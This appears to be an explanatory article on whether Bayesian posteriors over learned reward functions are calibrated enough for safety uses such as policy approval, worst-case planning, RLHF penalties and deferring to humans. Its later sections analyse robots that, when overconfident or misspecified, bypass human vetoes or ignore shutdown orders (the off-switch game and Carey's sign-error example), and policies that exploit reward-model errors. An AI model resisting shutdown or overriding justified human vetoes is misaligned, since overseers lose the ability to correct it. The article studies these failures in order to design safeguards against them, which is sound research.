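# Are posteriors over reward functions calibrated enough to base safety decisions on?

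## What is a posterior over reward functions, and when is it calibrated?

A reward function assigns each situation, or each output of a system, a number for how desirable it is. Nobody knows how to write one down for most of what people want, so engineers have systems learn it from a person's actions or from the person's comparisons between pairs of outputs. More than one reward function usually fits this evidence. A posterior over reward functions assigns each candidate a probability given the evidence, and it is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the things they describe turn out to be true.

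Proposals for cautious AI depend on that agreement. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives two reasons for wanting uncertainty about a learned reward. A system can ask the user the questions whose answers would teach it most, and where its uncertainty is large, it can defer to a human or act to avoid the worst outcomes. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) makes a similar case for medicine, where it would be irresponsible to test half-learned policies on patients. Both uses of uncertainty fail if the probabilities are wrong, because a system that is sure of a mistaken reward has no reason to ask questions or act cautiously.

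### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action in a state and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. The reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The discounted return adds up the rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less. The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on.

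Suppose a person at a garden gate can reach the front door in two steps, either by a path or across a lawn. The gate and the path have reward 0, the lawn has −1, the door has 10 and ends the walk, and γ is 0.9. Then Q*(gate, path) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and Q*(gate, lawn) = 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 7.2.

A flawless planner with these rewards would take the path every time. People are less regular, and a learner needs some assumed link from a person's reward function to the person's choices, known as a choice model. The standard one, the Boltzmann model, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ*):

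$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 2, the person at the gate takes the path on 86% of trips. That share approaches 50% as β falls towards zero and 100% as β grows.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) runs this model backwards. The learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to candidate reward functions before any data, and updates them by Bayes' rule:

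$$P(r \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(D)}$$

Here D is the set of observed states and actions, and P(D | r) is the product of the choice model's probabilities for them. Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions, one for a person who minds the lawn as above and one for a person who does not, and gives each a probability of one half. The lawn-minder takes the path on 86% of trips and the indifferent person on 50%. One trip by the path raises the probability of the lawn-minder to 63%, and five in a row raise it to 94%. Those figures depend on β. At β = 0.5 the lawn-minder takes the path only 61% of the time, and the same five trips raise the probability only to 73%.

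*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach, assuming that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that their policy stays the same over time. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same choice model. The reason to infer a whole distribution is that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, a high reward at any one of three states explains the same behaviour. In the garden, both routes reach the door in two steps, so the door's reward cancels out of the comparison, and the learner finds out nothing about how much the person wants to reach the door, however many trips from the gate it watches.

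Some uses of a posterior barely depend on its width. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the posterior's mean reward. A system that optimises only the average will therefore behave the same way under a narrow posterior as under a very wide one with the same mean. The width matters when the system guards against bad cases or decides whether to ask, which are the uses that safety proposals involve.

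### Comparisons, reward models and ensembles

Developers of language models mostly work from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of preferring y a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

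This is the Boltzmann model with two options and with β absorbed into the scale of the reward. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a neural network that learns to score answers by making the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula.

An ordinary reward model returns one number per answer, and, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a single number includes no measure of its own uncertainty. The model also yields probabilities, but they assume its rewards are correct. For example, if the rewards of two answers really differ by 1, annotators would favour the better answer 73% of the time. That percentage doesn't measure how likely the difference is to be 1.

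The most common remedy is an ensemble: several reward models, trained separately, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes the simplest kind as the same training run repeated with different random seeds, sometimes on resampled data. Cheaper kinds share one large language model and train only small separate parts on top. With K members that give an answer the scores r₁ to r_K, the ensemble's estimate and its variance are

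$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\hat\mu)^2$$

Ensembles are usually small, so the variance across their members is a rough estimate. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71% for five members.

Ensemble members can also give an answer different scores even when they agree on how much better it is than its rival. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the Bradley-Terry probability, so training does not determine the constant. Suppose three members score one answer at 2, 5 and −1, and its rival at 1, 4 and −2. Every member puts the first answer ahead by exactly 1, but the standard deviation of its score is 3, which looks like deep uncertainty. For this reason, *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that pulls scores towards zero, and notes that practitioners often omit it.

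Disagreement between ensemble members should capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true reward function and which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the labels, and more labels of the same kind will not remove it. A common way to separate the two is to take the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the members' own predictions. If one member gives a preference a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each member's own entropy is 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both members give 50%, the average prediction is the same, but the epistemic part is zero. A system deciding whether to ask for more labels should treat these cases differently.

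The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on modelling choices. *RewardUQ* assumes one fixed reward function and puts all the randomness in the annotator's choice, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic by definition. Other researchers treat the reward itself as noisy, which makes some of the uncertainty aleatoric. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that disagreement within an ensemble is epistemic if someone will pick one member to use, but counts as part of the predictor's noise if the ensemble acts as a single predictor.

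An ensemble is also not a posterior in the sense of Bayes' rule. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that comes from which data were sampled and a part that comes from randomness in training. Ensemble members that differ only in their random seeds reflect only the training part. That part was larger in the paper's classification experiments, which would explain why ensembles work as well as they do. But the paper's theory assumes that some setting of the network's parameters matches the truth, which is a strong assumption for human preferences.

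### Three things to calibrate

For predicted choices the definition is exact. Let p̂ be the predicted probability that a person prefers y, and let Y be 1 if the person does and 0 otherwise. The predictions are calibrated if, for every value p,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

Among all the comparisons with a prediction of 80%, people should prefer y in 80%. Since exact repeats of a prediction are rare, evaluators sort n predictions into M bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

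$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{mean prediction}_m\,\big|$$

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. Say 600 of 1,000 predictions average 90% and come true 80% of the time, while the other 400 average 60% and come true 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. As an average, it does not show that all of the error sits among the confident predictions.

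A low ECE can also be uninformative. Evaluators of preference models often count every comparison in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does, which makes exactly half the labels 1. A model that answers 50% to everything would therefore have an ECE of zero.

Intervals for the reward itself call for coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval. For N states or outputs with true rewards r_i and intervals [l_i, u_i],

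$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,l_i \le r_i \le u_i\,]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it does not. Intervals at the 90% level should have a coverage of 0.9. Lower coverage means overconfidence, and higher coverage means that the intervals are wider than they need to be.

Decisions depend on the value of a policy, which is the return it would earn under the true reward. A policy's regret is how far that return falls short of the best policy's. A posterior over rewards implies a distribution over both value and regret, and coverage applies to them in the same way.

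Good calibration on choices is weak evidence of good calibration on rewards or values, as the garden example shows. Suppose the learner knows the rewards of the path and the door, and has watched thousands of trips from the gate. It gives the path a probability of 86% on each trip, and the person takes the path on 86% of trips, so the ECE is zero. The learner must then plan a route from a shed where no observed trip has started. It can go through a flower bed and reach the door in two steps, or go around by four squares of path and reach it in five. The trips from the gate give no information about the flower bed's reward, so the posterior for that reward is still the prior, say a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But the person treasures the flowers, and the bed's true reward is −10.

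| Quantity | According to the posterior | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Trips from the gate that follow the path | 86% | 86% |
| Reward of the flower bed | 90% interval from −1.6 to 1.6 | −10 |
| Return from the shed through the bed | 90% interval from 6.6 to 9.6 | −0.9 |

The long way round earns 5.9. A learner that maximises the average return walks through the flower bed instead, with a regret of 6.8. A cautious learner that judges each route by its average return over the worst tenth of cases does the same, because the route through the bed still scores 6.5. If the prior's standard deviation had been 10, the interval would have contained the true value and the cautious learner would have taken the long way round. No test on trips from the gate could have distinguished the two priors.

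Calibration scores for rewards and for choices also differ in experiments. Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 small grids with random rewards, simulated a person's moves on them, and checked 90% intervals for the rewards and for the person's action probabilities. For AVRIL, the approximate method of Chan and van der Schaar, the intervals held the true reward in 52% of states and the true action probabilities in 73% of cases. Both figures are well below 90%, but checking only the choices would have made the method look much better than it was.

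### What an exact posterior guarantees

Bayesian inference guarantees coverage under conditions set out in *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026). The true parameter is drawn from the prior, the data are then drawn from the assumed model, and the analyst computes the exact posterior. Then, given the data, the true parameter is a random draw from the posterior, so an interval with 90% of the posterior's probability contains it with 90% probability. Because this holds for every data set, it also holds on average over all possible data sets. For rewards, the first two conditions mean that the person's reward function comes from the prior and that the choice model is true.

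The guarantee is an average over people and, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns, does not hold for any single value of the parameter. Suppose that how much people like walking on lawns varies normally, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the learner gets one measurement per person with noise of the same size. Exact 90% intervals then contain the true value for 98% of people at the mean, but for only 25% of people three standard deviations away, because the prior pulls the estimate towards the mean. Coverage across the whole population is still 90%, even though the intervals miss the true value for most people with preferences this unusual.

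The same logic gives a practical test, described in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018). Draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, run the inference, and record where the parameter ranks among the posterior samples. Over many rounds, every rank should come up equally often, and a pile-up at both ends means that the posteriors are too narrow. The paper states that the test checks only the computation, and doesn't ensure that the posterior covers the truth in any one case or that the model can represent the truth at all. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) notes that a method that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass, and calls this a realistic failure.

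Researchers can't measure the coverage of reward intervals for a real person, because they never observe the person's reward function. They use three alternatives. Some, like Bajgar and colleagues, invent the rewards, which allows every kind of check but makes the simulated person follow the choice model exactly. Others predict held-out real choices, which tests only the choice predictions. Work on language models often uses a larger "gold" reward model in place of the human. Hahami and colleagues describe it as a model of how a person would score the answer, so good coverage of the gold scores shows that an ensemble can predict the gold model's scores, not necessarily a person's.

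### Four sources of error

Each condition of the guarantee can fail, and different evidence bears on each failure.

Imperfect computation is the easiest cause of miscalibration to detect. Exact posteriors over rewards are available only in special cases, and approximations tend to be too narrow. If a normal posterior is a third of its proper width, its 90% intervals contain the true value 42% of the time. Cai and colleagues deliberately narrowed a posterior by that factor, and their simulation method estimated a correction factor close to 3. This worked because the simulation used the right prior and model.

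Simulation can't help with the prior in the same way, because the simulated true reward functions are drawn from that prior. A poor prior has little effect when there is plenty of relevant data, but when there is none, as in the flower bed, the posterior is the same as the prior and is only as well calibrated as the designer's guess.

An error in the assumed choice model is worse, because more data do not correct it. Suppose the person at the gate gives crossing the lawn a reward of −1 but is careless, with a β of 0.5, while the learner assumes a β of 2. The person takes the path on 61% of trips. The learner explains that rate by inferring a careful person whose reward for crossing the lawn is only −0.25. Each further trip narrows the interval around −0.25, while the learner still predicts accurately how often the person takes the path.

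The fourth source is inputs unlike the training data. In principle, a posterior should widen on such inputs, and Chan and van der Schaar list this among the benefits of Bayesian inference, since the uncertainty shows where there were no demonstrations. Nothing requires an ensemble of neural networks to do the same. Its members learn from much the same data and may extrapolate in the same direction, so they may agree on a wrong answer. Leike and colleagues judged in 2018 that handling unfamiliar inputs reliably would need better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide. The problem is worse for reward models than for most predictors, because a policy being trained against a learned reward moves towards whatever scores highly, including outputs that no annotator has compared.

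## Which safety decisions use reward uncertainty, and how do they fail when it is wrong?

Suppose a system is choosing between an action and doing nothing, which has a reward of 0. Its posterior for the action's reward is normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts the chance of a negative reward at 0.6%. If a calibrated posterior would have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1, the real chance is 16%. A typical safety rule approves an action only if the 5th percentile of the posterior for its reward is positive. The system computes a 5th percentile of 0.34 and acts. The calibrated value is −0.64, so under the rule the system should have done nothing.

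The error in the standard deviation matters here because the rule depends on the tail of the distribution. Other decisions depend on other features of the posterior, so an error that ruins one decision can be harmless to another.

| Decision | What the posterior must get right | Cost of too narrow a posterior | Cost of too wide a posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a policy if its regret is very probably small | The upper end of the distribution of regret | Harmful policies pass | Good policies stay unused |
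| Plan for the worst cases | The average of the lower tail | Plans run the risks they should avoid | Detours and inaction |
| Penalise uncertain answers, with a tuned penalty | The relative sizes of the variances | Little, if all variances are wrong by the same factor | Little, on the same condition |
| Penalise uncertain answers, with a fixed formula | The variances themselves | Training favours answers with overrated rewards | The policy stays too close to its starting model |
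| Choose the next question | The ranking of the uncertainties | Little, if the ranking is right | Little, if the ranking is right |
| Stop asking questions | The upper end of the distribution of regret | The system stops too early | Needless questions |
| Let a human veto an action | The mean and variance, and some probability on both good and bad outcomes | The system overrides justified vetoes | The system accepts mistaken vetoes |

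### Approving a policy

Before a hospital lets a robot lift patients out of bed, it would want to know how much worse the robot's learned policy could be than the best one. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses this example to introduce a method for estimating that gap from demonstrations alone. The method draws reward functions from the posterior, computes the policy's regret as if each one were the true reward, and takes a high quantile of those regrets. Under the posterior, the policy's regret has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95% quantile, for instance.

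A finite sample can put the quantile too low, so Brown and Niekum go a little further up the sorted list. With N samples and a quantile α, they report the regret at position

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. Their grid experiments kept 495 samples, which makes the bound on the 95% quantile the 478th smallest regret instead of the 471st. This margin allows only for sampling noise. If the posterior is wrong, more samples just locate the wrong quantile more precisely.

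The method assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The absolute values of the weights must add up to 1, because without a fixed scale the regret could be any size. The prior is uniform over such weights. The method also assumes the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, with a β supplied by the user.

The main tests satisfied these assumptions. Brown and Niekum generated 200 random 9×9 grids, drew the true weights at random from the set that the prior covers, and gave the learner optimal demonstrations with β set to 100. The bound on the 95% quantile was above the true regret in 98% of cases, and the bound on the 99% quantile was above it in all of them. The bounds were also tight enough to be useful. An earlier theoretical guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the 95% bound from a single demonstration.

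The results were worse when the demonstrator chose a random action 20% of the time. With β between 1 and 10, the bounds still held in nearly all cases, but with β at 50 they often fell below the true regret. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so 50 was within the usual range. A user who could not see the true regret would have had no warning, because raising β tightens the bound, which looks like an improvement.

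Comparing policies requires less accurate regret bounds than certifying that one is safe. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the learner a single demonstration of safe driving and asked it to rank three policies. The bound on regret was 0.85 for a policy that avoided collisions, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. This order is correct, and halving all three bounds would not change it. But a hospital that wanted to keep regret below a fixed limit would need the values of the bounds to be accurate.

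This method has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it samples. For an Atari game, that would take more than ten hours per sample, according to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduces a faster method, Bayesian REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations. A neural network first learns to summarise the screen in 64 numbers and then stays fixed. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the rankings under any set of weights, so testing a candidate set takes only a few multiplications. A laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. However, the posterior covers only the weights, not the network, so it includes no uncertainty about whether the 64 numbers capture what the reward depends on.

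The researchers computed a 5% lower bound on the return of several policies. One policy did nothing, which in some games lets a player survive for a very long time and collect learned reward without scoring.

| Game | Policy | 5% lower bound on learned return | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of the partly trained agents | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | −1,557.1 | 0 |
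| Breakout | Best of the partly trained agents | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable learned reward | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Best of the partly trained agents | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Do nothing | 842.5 | 0 |

The lower bound worked in Beam Rider, where the do-nothing policy had the highest average return under the posterior, 102.5 against 57.6 for the best agent, and the problem showed only in the bound. In Breakout, a rule based on the bound would have rejected by far the best policy. That policy scored 401, but the demonstrations had never scored above 32, so its posterior was very wide. In Seaquest, the same rule would have selected the do-nothing policy. Adding one ranked demonstration corrected the order of the policies in Seaquest, and adding two corrected it in Breakout, but someone had to notice the problem before adding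 them.

Bayesian REX gave the do-nothing policy the lowest bound in three of the study's five games. An ensemble of five networks did so in four, but it was too pessimistic about some other policies. In Beam Rider, its bounds for two policies that scored over 5,000 were far below its bound for one that scored 454. Bayesian REX also misranked some policies trained on a learned reward. In another Beam Rider test, it gave one such policy a bound of 38.1 and a policy trained on the real score a bound of 19.5, but the first scored 649 and the second 2,135. These results are evidence only about ranking, because learned returns and game scores are in different units and the experiments therefore could not measure coverage.

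### Planning for the worst cases

A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. Suppose an action has a reward of 1 with 97% probability and −20 with 3% probability. Its 5% lower bound is 1, the same as for an action that is certain to have a reward of 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst cases. For the first action, the worst 5% consists of the 3% at −20 and 2% at 1, so the CVaR is −11.6.

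Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, plan with CVaR over a posterior. The posterior can come from demonstrations or from inverse reward design, which treats a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. They use an equivalent definition of CVaR that works for any distribution of returns X:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X] = \max_{c}\left(c - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - X,\,0)\big]\right)$$

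For the action above, with α at 0.95, the maximum is at c = 1, where the formula gives 1 − 20 × 0.03 × 21 = −11.6. When the posterior is a list of sampled reward functions, the formula turns the search for the best policy into a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently, whereas optimising a quantile directly is NP-hard. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to problems too large for a linear programme.

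CVaR depends on an accurate average of the tail, the part of a distribution that samples estimate worst. Even an ensemble of five independent draws from a perfect posterior would miss the 3% chance of −20 in 86% of cases, and the CVaR would then be 1. With five equally weighted members, the average of the worst 5% is always the lowest score. Errors in the posterior's width also affect CVaR. For the action at the start of this section, the CVaR over the worst 5% is 0.17 under the system's posterior and −1.06 under the calibrated one.

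A posterior that is too wide leads to unnecessary detours. In the garden example, a prior standard deviation of 10 for the flower bed sends a cautious learner the long way round. If the bed's true reward is 0, the learner gets a return of 5.9 instead of 8.1. Brown, Niekum and Petrik warn that a car planning only for improbable disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway. They therefore maximise a weighted average of the mean return and the CVaR, with weights that depend on the stakes. A car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner can risk crossing an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The weights let the designer choose how much caution to apply, but they do not correct a posterior with the wrong width.

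### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from its starting model π₀, and the KL coefficient τ sets the price of moving. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/τ) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the developers have a distribution p over each answer's reward, they need to choose one number to use as r.

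Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious choice. Imagine an opponent who can replace p with any other distribution q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who must pay τ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is what remains after the opponent's best move:

$$\tilde r = \min_{q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

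$$q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\tau}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

so the opponent moves probability towards low rewards. The divergence of q* from p is −E[r]/τ − log C, with the expectation taken under q*. Multiplying this by τ and adding the expected reward cancels the two expectations and leaves

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

This is never more than the mean. Two familiar ways of combining an ensemble's scores are its limits. When τ is very large, exp(−r/τ) is close to 1 − r/τ and the formula gives the mean. When τ is very small, the lowest score dominates the expectation and the formula gives the minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), and therefore

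$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

If four members of an ensemble score an answer at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3, the mean score is 1 and the sample variance is 5.

| τ | Exact formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.50 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −4.00 |

Hahami and colleagues point out that the normal formula fails at τ = 0.5, where it gives a reward lower than any ensemble member's. They still recommend the formula for small ensembles, which give too little information to estimate more than a mean and a rough variance.

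Developers had already been subtracting a multiple of the variance, but they chose the multiple by trial and error. This tuning can hide miscalibration, because if every variance is a sixth of its proper size, a multiple six times as large produces the right penalties. Hahami and colleagues suspect that this has been happening, and conclude that calibration becomes essential once τ fixes the multiple at 1/(2τ). For the action from the start of the section, at τ = 0.25, the stated standard deviation of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.32 and an effective reward of 0.68. The correct standard deviation of 1 would give a penalty of 2 and an effective reward of −1. Compared with an action whose reward is certainly 0, training should make this action 55 times less likely relative to the starting model, but the understated standard deviation makes it 15 times more likely.

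Neither version of the penalty can correct a variance that is wrong in different ways for different answers. If all members of an ensemble overrate an answer by the same amount, the variance for that answer is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives no penalty. If the variance is too large for unusual answers, training passes over good answers because they are unfamiliar.

The formula's caution is a design choice and doesn't follow from the posterior. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with both minus signs removed, in which the policy is a Bayesian posterior over answers and uncertainty raises the effective reward. They recommend the cautious version for preventing a policy from exploiting errors in a reward model. That version simplifies by setting the penalty on the opponent equal to the penalty for moving the policy, and they note that the two could differ.

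### Asking questions

A system that can ask a person for help does not have to avoid everything uncertain. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the bound on regret to decide which demonstrations to request. For each possible starting state, the robot estimates a high quantile of its current policy's regret. It asks for a demonstration from the state where this quantile is highest, updates its posterior, and repeats until the highest quantile is below a threshold.

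In an older method, the robot asks questions where it is least sure which action is right, but this can waste questions. In one example grid, its second question was about a feature that no route from that part of the grid could avoid, so the answer could not help. In tests on 8×8 grids with 48 features, asking where the potential regret was highest improved the policy faster than the older method did.

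The robot only has to rank the states correctly to choose a question, but it needs the actual size of the regret to decide when to stop. If all its regret estimates are half of what they should be, it asks about the same states but stops too soon. If they are twice what they should be, it keeps asking after its policy is good enough.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) studies when to stop collecting demonstrations. It divides the regret by the difference in return between the best policy and a random one, so that a user can set the threshold as a percentage. In 5×5 grids with simulated optimal demonstrations, the bound on regret was correct in almost every grid and close to zero after five or six demonstrations. As in Brown and Niekum's main tests, the demonstrations fit the choice model's assumptions.

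### Deferring to a human

Most safety proposals also want a system to accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed when uncertainty about the reward gives it a reason to. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human, but does not know U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. A perfectly rational human allows the plan if U is positive and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as good as either alternative. If the plan looks good on average, the advantage of waiting over acting at once is the harm that the human's veto prevents:

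$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \mathbb{E}[U] = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$$

For the action from the start of the section, this advantage is 0.0008 with the stated standard deviation and 0.083 with the true one. If consulting the human lowers utility by 0.01, the system will not ask, although it should. A robot that is certain of U expects no benefit from waiting for a rational human, and it prefers not to wait for a human who might veto a good plan.

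Real people do make mistakes. Suppose that the human follows the Boltzmann model and allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). For a normal posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' condition for waiting simplifies to

$$\beta > \frac{2|\mu|}{\sigma^2}$$

When μ is positive, a benefit of size u is exp(2μu/σ²) times as likely under the posterior as a harm of the same size. The human is exp(βu) times as likely to judge a plan with either effect rightly as wrongly. Waiting for the human's judgement is worthwhile when the second factor is larger, because that judgement is then stronger evidence than the posterior.

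With the correct standard deviation of 1, the robot should wait for anyone whose β is above 2, but with the stated 0.4 it waits only if β is above 12.5. A person with a β of 5 would veto a plan worth −0.5 92% of the time, but the overconfident robot would bypass them. The opposite error also loses value. If the correct standard deviation is 0.4 and the robot's posterior has 1, the robot will wait for a person with a β of 3, who sometimes vetoes good plans. This loses about 0.05 per decision on average when the plan is worth 1.

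Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. The robot was most valuable to the human when the spread of its beliefs matched that of the true posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. A designer who makes a robot very unsure to keep it safe therefore also makes it less useful.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found in simulations that it is much safer for a robot to consider too many possible reward functions than too few. The robot receives an order at each step, infers the human's preferences from the orders so far, and may disobey. If its model is correct, acting on the posterior mean is on average at least as good as blind obedience, and better if the human makes mistakes. But when its reward functions lacked features the human cared about, the robot disobeyed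 too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than blind obedience.

A wrong β also changed what the Bayesian robot did, because β determines how much weight the orders have against the prior. It didn't affect a robot that used only the reward function that best fitted the orders, because changing β rescales that function without changing which action is best. Milli and colleagues used this simpler robot to build a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each, whether the reward function that best fits that order alone would have led to the same action. If the actions differ too often, the robot's model probably lacks something, and the robot goes on obeying.

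Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that safety arrangements that rely on reward uncertainty should never be the last line of defence. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what that reward is. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates its value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

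The faulty robot is still uncertain, and its probabilities for θ are correct. But the risky action looks better to it than the safe one whatever θ is, so no human order can change its decision, including an order to shut down. In 5% of cases the robot has the sign error and θ is 1, which gives a result of −50. These cases alone lower the expected value by 2.5, which makes it negative for every strategy the human could follow. Carey notes that a wrong prior could do the same. A wider posterior doesn't help if every reward function in it favours the same bad action.

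Carey also found a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. If the robot's software treats a good action and a bad action as the same action, and always performs the bad one, the robot will predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the test and then do harm.

If the robot's code forces it to shut down on command, the human in Carey's example can order the safe action, shut down any robot that disobeys, and get an expected value of 0.9. This works only if the robot cannot avoid situations where the human can give the command. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove or avoid the module even when the system's prior and reward function are wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach and gives separate reward terms for safety strict priority over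 the task reward. The decision to shut down then doesn't depend on how confident the system is about the task reward.

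## Does Markov chain sampling reach the true posterior?

The regret bounds and worst-case averages in the last section are computed from reward functions sampled from the posterior. If the sample leaves out the reward functions under which a policy does harm, the policy will look safe even when the prior and the choice model are right. Researchers usually draw the sample with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a kind of random walk that would reach the posterior if it ran forever, but it is hard to tell how close a finite run has come.

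### A random walk with the right long-run frequencies

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior and divides by P(D). The product is easy enough to compute for one candidate reward function, but P(D) is the sum of the products for all candidates. An 8×8 grid with ten possible reward levels per square has 10⁶⁴ candidates. MCMC compares candidates two at a time using the ratio of their posteriors, so P(D) cancels.

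In the simplest version, the walk starts at some candidate r, picks a nearby candidate r′ at random, and moves there with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(D \mid r')\,P(r')}{P(D \mid r)\,P(r)}\right)$$

If the walk stays at r, it counts r again. In the garden example, five trips by the path make the indifferent person 0.067 times as probable as the lawn-minder. The walk therefore always accepts a move to the lawn-minder and accepts the reverse move 6.7% of the time. Moves in the two directions balance when the walk spends 94% of its time at the lawn-minder, which equals the lawn-minder's posterior probability. This property, called detailed balance, gives the right long-run frequencies as long as the walk can get from any candidate to any other.

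The early steps depend on where the walk began, so users discard them as warm-up. Mixing is how quickly the walk comes to represent the whole distribution.

### PolicyWalk and its theorem

Ramachandran and Amir introduced a sampler called PolicyWalk along with Bayesian IRL itself. A candidate is a vector of N rewards, one per state, restricted to the points of a fine grid. The algorithm works as follows:

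1. Start at a random reward vector and compute its optimal policy.
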